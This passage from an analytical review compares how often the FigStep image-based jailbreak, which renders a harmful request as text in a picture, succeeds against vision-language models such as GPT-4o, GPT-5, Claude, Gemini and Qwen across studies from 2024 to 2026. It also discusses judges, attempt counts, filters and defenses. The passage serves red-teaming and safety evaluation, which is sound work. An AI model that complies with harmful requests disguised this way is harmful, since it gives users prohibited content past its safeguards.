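Gong and colleagues' seven-question gap is much weaker evidence on its own, since it would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the models were equally vulnerable. If the team gave GPT-4o their usual five attempts, it reached the higher rate with half as many attempts as GPT-4V, and the true gap is wider than the reported one. They may also have tested the models months apart. The two studies aren't fully independent because they share the SafeBench questions, but the MM-SafetyBench result extends the finding to different questions and images.

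The HarmBench results, 11.5% for GPT-4V and 18.57% for GPT-4o, are consistent with this ranking. They add little support for it because they come from separate studies with different samples, and only the GPT-4V sample included advice questions.

GPT-4o's rate may be higher partly because it answers more harmful questions in any form. Ying and colleagues also typed 2,000 plain harmful requests from another collection. The average rate across that collection's 16 topics, as judged by GPT-4o, was 9.3% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for GPT-4V. In Gong and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's rate was ten points higher than GPT-4V's in the typed baseline and 14 points higher under FigStep.

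In Ying and colleagues' FigStep test, however, the two models' baselines for typed requests differed by only 1.6 points. The rest of the gap appeared when the request was presented as an image, which made GPT-4V safer and GPT-4o less safe. GPT-4o also resisted nearly all of the study's text-only jailbreaks better than GPT-4V did, so it wasn't simply the weaker model.

Ying and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's weakness came from its design, since it processes text and images in a single network and may combine them more effectively. A model that connects the instruction to the picture more reliably would be better at completing a FigStep list. The gap between the two models could also come from GPT-4V's strong tendency to refuse when any picture is present, or from a difference in the filters around the models. The team couldn't tell these explanations apart because they could observe only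 the replies.

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4V to harmful requests written in images. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published two months after their study, reported no added risks from text and vision.

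## FigStep as a comparison method in studies of 2024 and 2025

After the first re-tests of GPT-4o, researchers mostly used FigStep for comparison. Some ran it alongside their own new attacks, and others included it in a benchmark of many attacks. Their papers provide most of the FigStep rates for models released between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

In these studies, closed models nearly always resisted FigStep better than open-weight ones, but newer models weren't consistently safer than older ones from the same developer. Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because many authors had something to gain from a high or low rate.

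### The studies and their results

Four of the papers present a new attack and compare it with FigStep to show how much better it works. The earliest, *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The other three appeared in 2025: *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*, *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) and *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues).

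*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested FigStep and several other simple ways of hiding a request in a picture or sound recording. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13 attacks and 15 defenses. An earlier benchmark, *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is not in the table below because it covers only older open-weight models, but it includes a useful control.

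All of these teams ran FigStep themselves. Most of the models are newer than the ones Gong and colleagues tested, and none of the new GPT-4o rates matches their 48%. The table gives the date each paper appeared, so the tests took place no later than that. Where a cell has two values, they are for the two question sets in the order listed. A dash means there is no figure.

| Study | Model and version | Questions | Attempts | Judge | Typed baseline | FigStep |
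|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Dec 2024 | GPT-4o, Aug 2024 | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | 5 | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | – | 33.0% / 6.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Dec 2024 | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | 5 | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | – | 39.0% / 42.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Dec 2024 | o1 | SafeBench | 5 | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | – | 34.8% |
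| Wang and colleagues, Dec 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | 5 | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | – | 16.6% / 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Dec 2024 | Qwen-VL-Max, Aug 2024 | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | 5 | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | – | 92.6% / 48.7% |
| *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks*, May 2025 | GPT-4o | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | up to 5 | – | – | 24.1% / 27.4% |
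| *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks*, May 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | up to 5 | – | – | 29.9% / 41.6% |
| *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks*, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | SafeBench / MM-SafetyBench | up to 5 | – | – | 50.1% / 63.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o | AdvBench-M | 1 | GPT-4o, above 5 out of 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench-M | 1 | GPT-4o, above 5 out of 10 | 0% | 2.0% |
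| Jiang and colleagues, June 2025 | GPT-4.1-nano | AdvBench-M | 1 | GPT-4o, above 5 out of 10 | 0% | 11.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, June 2025 | Qwen2-VL, 72B | AdvBench-M | 1 | GPT-4o, above 5 out of 10 | 0% | 44.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, June 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | AdvBench-M | 1 | GPT-4o, above 5 out of 10 | 0% | 44.7% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Llama 4 | Own set: general harm / weapons of mass destruction | 1 | GPT-4.1, yes or no | – | 9.1% / 75% |
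| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | GPT-4o | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 2.6% / 0.7% | 11.7% / 6.7% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 3.9% / 0% | 16.6% / 1.7% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 0.1% / 0% | 3.1% / 2.7% |
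| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 16.5% / 3.9% | 17.0% / 12.1% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 20.9% / 5.9% | 28.3% / 11.6% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Llama 4 | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 11.6% / 4.8% | 64.2% / 43.3% |
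| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | Gemma 3 | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 7.7% / 1.7% | 39.5% / 35.9% |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Oct 2025 | DeepSeek-VL2 | MM-SafetyBench / HADES | up to 5 | GPT-4, top score only | 70.5% / 83.2% | 87.1% / 86.5% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | GPT-4o | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 9.7% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | GPT-5 | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 4.2% |
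| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 4.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 15.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | Gemma 3, 27B | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 28.3% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-VL2 | Own set | – | Three-part score | – | 44.5% |

The rates for Jiang and colleagues combine their eight topics, which have about 30 requests each and 246 in total.

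### Why GPT-4o's rate ranges from 0.4% to 33%

The choice of questions explains much of the spread in GPT-4o's results. Wang and colleagues used all 500 SafeBench questions, including the 150 that ask for legal, financial or health advice. In one run, for which they published results by topic, FigStep succeeded on 127 of the 150 advice questions (85%) and 26 of the other 350 (7.4%), so advice questions accounted for more than four fifths of the successes.

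Their judge checked each answer for refusal words, then had GPT-4o-mini rate it from 1 to 5. It was stricter than most in that only a 5 counted as a successful attack. But the policy it used forbids models from giving tailored legal, financial or medical advice, so an ordinary answer to an advice question could score 5. Ying and colleagues' GPT-4o judge had labelled only 15% of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions harmful.

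Wang and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3, first to drop questions it didn't classify as unsafe and then to score the answers to the remaining 307. On these, FigStep's rate against GPT-4o was 6.2%, close to the 7.4% for the seven harmful topics. Their own attack stayed above 96% against GPT-4o in both sets of results, which they describe as aligned, but FigStep's rate fell by about four fifths.

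Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead shrinks in the same way. It was 16 points safer than GPT-4o on the full set (16.6% against 33.0%) but only three points safer on the 307 unsafe questions (3.3% against 6.2%), a gap that could be due to chance. On MM-SafetyBench, from which the team had removed mild questions, GPT-4o did slightly better than Claude. Much of Claude's apparent advantage may have come from its greater caution about giving advice.

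Jiang and colleagues used requests about subjects such as explosives, drugs and hacking, left out advice topics, and allowed one attempt. FigStep succeeded on one of 246 requests against GPT-4o. Against the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL it succeeded on 110, or 44.7%, close to the 50.1% that *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* reports for SafeBench. Qwen2.5-VL's rate changed little between the two sets of questions, whereas GPT-4o seems to have refused nearly all but the mild questions.

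GPT-4o's answers also show how a judge can misscore responses to FigStep prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes completed the list without providing the content requested in the title. Given a title about ways to self-harm, it listed coping methods such as breathing exercises and keeping a journal. The researchers scored this answer 3 and counted it as a failed attack, but a refusal-word list would have counted it as a successful one.

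The team reported FigStep's SafeBench rate against the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in three tables, as 33.0%, 34.0% and 30.6%. These figures differ by up to 3.4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much a rate can vary between runs. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1, so the study doesn't show that o1's longer reasoning made it more or less vulnerable.

### How much five attempts add

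Several of these studies count a request as a success if any of five attempts works. For three models, it is possible to estimate what the rate would have been with one attempt, because *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* gives the average number of queries per question. An attack that never worked averaged exactly 5.00 queries, which suggests that the testers stopped at the first success and gave up after five failures. If s is the share of questions that succeeded and k is the average number of attempts those questions needed, the average number of queries is

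s × k + 5 × (1 − s)

For GPT-4o on SafeBench, the average was 4.12 and s was 24.07%, so k is about 1.3 and most of the successes must have come on the first attempt. The single-attempt rate was about 16% if the remaining successes all came on the second attempt, and about 22% if they all came on the fifth. The same calculation gives a single-attempt rate of 16% to 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 41% to 48% for Qwen2.5-VL.

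Extra attempts therefore added at most eight percentage points to FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o. The number of attempts matters less here than for the original GPT-4V result, where the single-attempt rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 34%. The small increase also fits the breakdown by topic, since repeated attempts add little when a model readily answers advice questions and consistently refuses the rest.

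### The same typed baseline, a very different FigStep rate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues provide the best comparison between closed and open-weight models because they tested 11 models on the same questions and included a typed baseline. They took 806 questions from six clearly harmful topics in MM-SafetyBench and 750 from HADES, which covers violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. Neither selection includes advice topics. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a request counted as successful if any of up to five answers scored 5.

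The table below shows their average results for three groups of models. The closed models are GPT-4V, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Models | MM-SafetyBench, typed | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep | HADES, typed | HADES, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six closed models | 8.5% | 14.5% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL | 8.6% | 47.8% | 2.5% | 39.8% |
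| DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 70.4% |

Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL refused typed requests about as reliably as the closed models did. When the same requests were given as FigStep prompts, these three models gave prohibited answers three to six times as often as the closed ones. Their developers had evidently trained them to refuse harmful text, but the models were much less cautious when the text was in an image. DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-1.6 answered more than half of the requests on average even when typed, so FigStep had less room to raise the rate.

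Filters, rather than better training, may explain the closed models' advantage. The team reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds a moderation layer to OpenAI's own safeguards. But the gap remains when OpenAI's models are excluded. The two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 16.1% on MM-SafetyBench and 8.8% on HADES under FigStep. Anthropic and Google may also run their own filters, and the study's results can't rule this out.

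Claude Sonnet 4 gave prohibited answers to 16.5% of the typed MM-SafetyBench questions, a surprisingly high baseline given that Anthropic reported harmless answers to about 99% of plainly prohibited requests. A 1% failure rate would rise to at most about 5% over five attempts, so the rest of the difference must come from the questions, the judge or how the testers accessed the model. FigStep raised Claude's rate on this set by less than half a point. Without the baseline, the 17.0% rate with FigStep would suggest a weakness in reading images that this test doesn't show.

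The paper calls its Qwen model Qwen3-VL but cites the technical report for Qwen2-VL, so it is unclear which model it tested. Leaving out the Qwen results changes little, because Llama 4 and Gemma 3 show the same pattern.

Jiang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast. Their baseline paired each typed request with an image, using a blank one if the question set supplied none, and all five models refused every request. With FigStep, both 72-billion-parameter Qwen models complied with 44.7% of requests. Because the baseline also included images, their mere presence can't explain the increase.

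### A stricter definition of success

Jia and colleagues tested the widest range of models and used the strictest definition of success. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 for the severity of the harm it could cause, and from 1 to 5 for how well it fulfilled the request and how detailed it was. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores were at least 3. The requests cover 50 kinds of risk. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 1,500 requests, which would make most of the rates accurate to within two or three percentage points.

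The main comparison covers five closed and five open-weight models. FigStep averaged 12.5% on the closed models and 39.0% on the open ones. Even the most vulnerable closed model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash (24.3%), had a lower rate than the least vulnerable open one, Gemma 3 (28.3%). GLM-4.1V had the highest rate of the ten, at 51.3%.

LLaVA-1.5 has a rate of 15.5% on the same benchmark, but Gong and colleagues' reviewers counted successes on 84% to 88% of questions for that model. The whole difference must come from the method, so rates of 4% or 10% on this benchmark are not evidence that closed models improved on the 34% reported for GPT-4V.

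Taken literally, the results also mean that open-weight models became more vulnerable after 2023, since all of the newer ones scored well above LLaVA-1.5. Part of the reason may be that they write better answers. Jia and colleagues note that an answer can lack detail because some caution remains or because the model isn't capable of more. A scoring rule that requires detail will therefore give a weak model a low attack success rate even if it tries to comply. This makes the benchmark a good measure of how useful a jailbroken answer would be, but a poor measure of whether models have learned to refuse.

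FigStep prompts succeeded 4.2% of the time against both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5's answers averaged 3.7 out of 5 for detail, compared with 1.5 for Claude's. Both models' answers averaged about 2 out of 10 for harm. GPT-5 apparently tended to write a full but harmless reply, while Claude tended to decline briefly. If the answers had been scored by checking for refusal words, GPT-5 might have been rated much more vulnerable than Claude.

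### What a blank picture does to the baseline

Weng and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024 on 200 requests from HarmBench. They measured how often the models complied with the typed requests alone, and how often they complied when a blank picture was added. Two judges scored all the responses.

| Average of six models | GPT-4 judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
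| Typed request | 29.2% | 22.6% |
| Typed request with a blank picture | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, FigStep scored 22 points above the typed baseline, but a blank picture alone accounted for 15 of those points. With the HarmBench classifier, FigStep scored lower than a blank picture. GPT-4 was given only the answer and checked it for anything unsafe, so it could count an unsafe answer as a success even if the answer didn't carry out the request.

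Two versions of MiniGPT-4 distort these averages. With GPT-4 as the judge, they complied with over 70% of typed requests accompanied by a blank picture but with only about 20% of FigStep prompts. On Qwen-VL, FigStep raised the compliance rate from 6.5% with a blank picture to 85.5% according to GPT-4, and from 4.5% to 42% according to the HarmBench classifier. The effect is clear with either judge and either baseline. On the two LLaVA models, FigStep's compliance rate was higher than the blank picture's according to GPT-4 but lower according to the classifier.

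The MiniGPT-4 results are also far below those of Gong and colleagues, who reported FigStep rates of 68% and 85% for versions built on the same language models. The new study used different questions, and its setup may have differed in other ways. Weng and colleagues weren't promoting an attack, so a gap like this can arise even when researchers have no wish to make FigStep look weak.

### Closed and open-weight models compared

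Four studies tested both closed and open-weight models and reported a FigStep rate for each model: Jiang and colleagues; Zhang, Yang and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; and *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*. In each study's main comparison, every closed model had a lower rate than every open-weight model on the same questions. Because the studies used different questions, judges and numbers of attempts, this pattern is much more reliable than any individual rate. Outside the main comparisons, the much older open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 15.5% in Jia and colleagues' test of defenses, which is below the rate for the closed model Doubao and slightly below that for Gemini 2.5 Flash, also closed.

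However, keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee resistance. Wang and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded on 92.6% of SafeBench questions against Qwen-VL-Max, which Alibaba offers as an online service. Llama Guard 3 gave almost the same figure, 89.6%, for the questions it classified as unsafe, so the advice questions can't explain this result as they can for GPT-4o. The other closed models in the study came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the difference probably reflects how much work each company had put into safety.

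Kumar and colleagues found an exception in the other direction with GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model that resisted their image attacks about as well as GPT-4o. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, no attack succeeded more than 24% of the time against either model, compared with 75% for FigStep against Llama 4. But the team accessed GLM-4.5V through its developer's service, which may have had filters that a downloaded copy would lack, while they ran Llama 4 on a third-party host.

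A model's vulnerability can also depend heavily on the subject. FigStep succeeded against the same Llama 4 models on only 9.1% of requests about more general harms, such as crime and hate speech, compared with the 75% above. A single rate for Llama 4 would therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the testers included.

### Newer versions were not consistently safer

The evidence for OpenAI's models is mixed. Jia and colleagues measured rates of 9.7% for GPT-4o and 4.2% for GPT-5, a clear improvement. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found GPT-5 safer on the HADES questions, where the rate fell from 6.7% to 1.7%, but less safe on MM-SafetyBench, where it rose from 11.7% to 16.6%. Both changes are too large to be due to chance, so GPT-5 seems to have become more resistant on some subjects and less resistant on others.

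They also found GPT-4o only one to two points more vulnerable than GPT-4V, which is within the margin of error. The gap was 16 points in Ying and colleagues' test. Azure's moderation layer may have narrowed the gap by catching the same prompts for both models, or OpenAI may have strengthened GPT-4o between the two tests. The paper doesn't give the release date of either model.

Two studies offer some indirect evidence that GPT-4o became more resistant to FigStep, but a stricter judge is a more likely explanation for their different results than a change in the model. On SafeBench's seven harmful topics, Ying and colleagues' results from spring 2024 give an attack success rate of 28.0% with one attempt. Wang and colleagues found 7.4% for the August version with five attempts, which should have raised the rate. However, Ying and colleagues' judge could count harmless, irrelevant answers as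 successes, while Wang and colleagues' judge accepted only answers that carried out the request completely. Gong and colleagues, who probably tested GPT-4o around September 2024, found successes on at least nine of 35 questions from these topics (about 26%).

Jiang and colleagues counted 28 successes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, released in April 2025, and five against GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024. Most of the 28 concerned explosives, firearms or finance. Nano is a smaller and cheaper class of model than mini, so this isn't strictly a comparison of successive versions, but it does show that a later model isn't always safer.

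Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests. On MM-SafetyBench, its rate for typed requests rose as much as its FigStep rate, so the newer model was more willing to answer requests in either form. On HADES, the typed rate rose by four points and the FigStep rate by nine, which suggests the weakness is partly specific to FigStep. Jia and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4 as resistant as GPT-5. The only older Claude model they tested was the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they didn't compare successive versions of Sonnet.

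FigStep succeeded on 110 of the 246 requests against each of two open-weight Alibaba models, Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL. The identical totals are a coincidence, since the rates for individual topics moved in both directions, but they make a substantial overall improvement unlikely.

### Who gains from a high or a low rate

Researchers who present a new attack have a reason to make FigStep look weak, because a low success rate for FigStep makes their own method more impressive. Even an honest comparison can favor the new attack, since a team usually spends weeks tuning its own method and then runs the older one as published. In their main results for GPT-4o-mini, for example, Jiang and colleagues used a setting of their attack that had done better than the alternatives they tried, but ran FigStep in its standard form.

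One version of Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 96.0% of SafeBench questions in their own study, but on only 73.3% in *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*. FigStep's rate fell by almost the same proportion between the two papers, from 33.0% to 24.1%. Authors typically get the best results from their own method, but a harsher judge or a different version of GPT-4o would explain both declines, so the comparison provides little evidence that either team treated FigStep unfairly.

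The choice of questions can favour FigStep over newer attacks. In Wang and colleagues' study, most of FigStep's successes came from the many SafeBench advice questions that GPT-4o answers readily. Without them, the gap between FigStep and the new attack would have been wider. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' paper gives FigStep's MM-SafetyBench average as 37.5%, but the rates for the 11 models average 34.5%, an error that also makes FigStep look stronger.

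Companies that sell protection for AI systems have the opposite incentive, since their products are worth more if models look vulnerable. Everyone who wrote *Beyond Text* works for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. Kumar and colleagues state that they left out types of sample that had little effect on the models they were testing. That selection raises the success rates, so the 75% for Llama 4 is best read as the rate on questions chosen partly because such attacks worked. Seven of the comics paper's nine authors work at the AI security lab of 360, a Chinese security company. Another, Zonghao Ying, led the 2024 re-test of GPT-4o, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.

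Benchmark authors can also have a stake in the results. Two of *MMJ-Bench*'s authors, Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang, helped develop one of the four defenses it tests. Several members of Jia and colleagues' team had earlier co-written the study by Ma and colleagues, which presented one of the attacks in the team's benchmark. One of them works at Alibaba and another team member works at ByteDance, and the team tested both companies' models. The results show no obvious favouritism, as ByteDance's Doubao did worst of the five closed models in the main comparison.

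A high FigStep rate on the undefended model helps researchers who are proposing a defense, because it leaves the defense more to reduce. Two tests of AdaShield, a warning in the prompt that tells the model to check the text and image for harmful content before answering, illustrate this. Jia and colleagues found that it cut FigStep's rate on GPT-4o from 9.7% to 1.3%, a drop of about eight points. In Wang and colleagues' test, the rate started at 30.6% and fell by 16 to 20 points, depending on where they placed the warning. The drop was about twice as large in that test, and most of the difference came from advice questions. On the seven harmful topics, the rate fell from 7.4% to zero.

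That last result contrasts with 2023, when Gong and colleagues' similar warning lowered FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 90% to 80%. GPT-4o could evidently recognize the remaining harmful requests once instructed to look for them. Most of the separate filters that Jia and colleagues tested were much less effective. Llama Guard 4, which screens the input before it reaches the model, lowered the rate on GPT-4o only from 9.7% to 9.4%, although another input filter, QGuard, cut it to 2.6%.

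## One protocol applied to six recent models

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) tested FigStep on six recent models with the same requests and judges, so the rates are easier to compare than those from separate studies. With one attempt per request, FigStep's success rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5.2 to 37% for the largest Qwen3-VL model.

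Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-highest rate, at 33%. Another 2026 study found a rate of about 1% for the same model, so the result needs confirmation.

### The test and its results

The team used 159 requests from HarmBench in six categories: illegal activities, cybercrime, misinformation, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, and general harm. None covers the legal, financial and health advice that raised many SafeBench rates. Some requests are still fairly mild, such as those about tools that collect email addresses or making a diesel truck emit black smoke.

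Three AI judges (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each answer a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. An answer counted as a success only if at least two judges found that it gave clear, usable information. When all three chose different labels, the team used the lowest one.

The table also shows results for the typographic images from *MM-SafetyBench*, which contain a written phrase but no picture of the subject.

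| Model | Released | FigStep, one attempt | FigStep, any of five | MM-SafetyBench text, one attempt | MM-SafetyBench text, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | October 2025 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 32.7% | 37.7% |
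| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 33.0% | 45.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | September 2025 | 37.0% | 49.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

Five of the models came out in late 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in 2026, so its result is not evidence of how models changed up to the end of 2025.

GPT-5.2 gave prohibited answers to six of the 159 requests when each was tried five times. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%.

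For Claude Haiku 4.5, five attempts raised the success rate only to 45.9%. If every request had the same 33% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the rate would have been about 86% (1 − 0.67⁵). Haiku seems to have answered some requests readily and refused many others consistently.

The single-attempt and any-of-five columns may not be fully comparable. Four of the single-attempt FigStep rates (3.0%, 4.0%, 33.0% and 37.0%) can't be shares of 159 requests, because no whole number of successes produces them. They would fit a run of 100 requests or an average over several attempts. For Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate didn't rise with four more attempts. That could happen if the models gave nearly identical answers each time, or if the team made only one attempt and entered the result in both columns. These problems can't explain the large gaps between models, but they make the exact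 gain from extra attempts uncertain.

### Two kinds of text image, two rankings

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the second most vulnerable of the six models to FigStep, but one of the three most resistant to MM-SafetyBench's text images. With a single attempt, FigStep succeeded against Haiku 33.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for MM-SafetyBench's images. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 11.3% for FigStep and 32.7% for MM-SafetyBench's images. With five attempts, FigStep succeeded on 73 requests against Haiku and MM-SafetyBench's images on eight, while the counts for Qwen3-VL-32B were 18 and 60. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

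Both attacks require the model to read text in a picture, so poor reading alone can't explain why each of these models did worse on a different one. FigStep puts the whole subject in the picture, whereas MM-SafetyBench puts only a key phrase there and leaves the rest of the question as typed text. Haiku may be better at recognizing a harmful request when part of it is typed, or it may be especially prone to completing lists. The success rates don't show which explanation is right.

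A single score for resistance to rendered text would hide this difference. Averaging the two single-attempt rates gives 19% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen3-VL-32B, so they look about equally vulnerable even though they failed on different prompts. A tester who used only the MM-SafetyBench images would have concluded that Haiku was nearly as resistant as GPT-5.2. Developers' general image-safety scores hide such differences even more.

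The average is less misleading for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had single-attempt rates below 5% on both kinds of image. Low rates on two formats are better evidence of general caution about rendered text than a low rate on one, but either model could still be vulnerable to a third format.

### What the rates leave open

Haiku is Anthropic's small, inexpensive model, so its result can't be generalized to the larger Sonnet and Opus models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) found that FigStep succeeded on about 1% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5. That study used different requests and a different judge, so the two results don't show how much safer Sonnet is, but they suggest that a 33% rate isn't typical of Claude models from late 2025.

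Two of the three judges, Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, were also test subjects. A model might judge its own answers too leniently, but the majority vote limits the effect because one judge can't overrule two that agree. In a check of 3,975 answers, all three judges agreed on 84.3%, so one biased judge could have changed at most 15.7% of those results. Only 24 of the disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Most involved replies based on a misunderstanding, which one judge might call irrelevant and another useful.

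The study doesn't report how often the models answered the FigStep requests when they were typed plainly. Azulay and colleagues compared their own new attacks with text-only versions, but those also disguised the request, so they can't serve as a baseline. Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 gave harmless answers to more than 99% of plainly prohibited typed requests. If its rate on HarmBench is similar, FigStep caused nearly all of the 33%. Alibaba reported no comparable figure for the two Qwen models, so it is harder to say how much of their rates came from the attack.

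A low success rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood 64.2% of the prompts in one of the study's own attacks and refused only 1.6%, so most of its apparent resistance was confusion. A more capable model with the same training might comply more often. The appendix doesn't give this breakdown for FigStep. FigStep's text is large and easy to read, so reading errors are probably less common, but a model can still describe the picture or fill in the list with something irrelevant.

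*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both problems, though it doesn't use FigStep. It gave 16 models the same instructions as typed text and as text in images. The effect of using images varied by model and didn't consistently increase compliance. This suggests that moving words into a picture isn't enough to get past a recent model's safeguards. Gong and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when showing LLaVA a picture of a harmful question and asking for an answer never succeeded.

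The benchmark also reports a conditional success rate that leaves out prompts the model misunderstood:

successes / (all prompts − misunderstood prompts)

If a model misunderstands 30 of 100 prompts and gives 14 prohibited answers, the ordinary rate is 14%, and the conditional rate, which counts only the 70 prompts it understood, is 20%. The ordinary rate describes the present risk from the attack, but the conditional rate is a better guide to whether the model would refuse if it could read the prompt.

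Every prompt in the benchmark combines the instruction with jailbreak wording and a related picture, so its overall rates aren't comparable with FigStep's. They range from 2.17% for GPT-5, which was also the judge, to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V.

### The same models in other 2026 studies

Three more papers from 2026 used FigStep as a comparison for a new attack:

- Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, ran the published FigStep code on 19 models with 750 HADES requests. They made one attempt per request and used two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and the HarmBench classifier.
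- Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICO*, tested five models on 200 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. They reported partial and full success separately.
- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in September and October 2026. They used the 13 topics in MM-SafetyBench, averaged five runs and had GPT-6 judge the answers.

The next table shows the models that appear in more than one study. The figures are single-attempt rates or averages over runs. The table gives both rates where Reza and colleagues' judges differed. Zhu and colleagues' figures are for full success.

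| Model | Azulay and colleagues | Reza and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Chen, Dawoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 0.5% / 1.3% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | – | – | 19.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 50.1% / 49.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | 3.2% / 3.3% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | – | 6.0% | – | – |
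| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 9.7% | 3.0% | – | 13% |

The largest disagreement is over Claude Haiku 4.5. One of Reza and colleagues' judges found four successes in 750 answers, and the other found ten. GPT-5.4 mini also rated how detailed each answer was, and Haiku's answers averaged 0.08 out of 10. Haiku evidently gave almost no harmful information, so a strict threshold for success can't explain the low rate.

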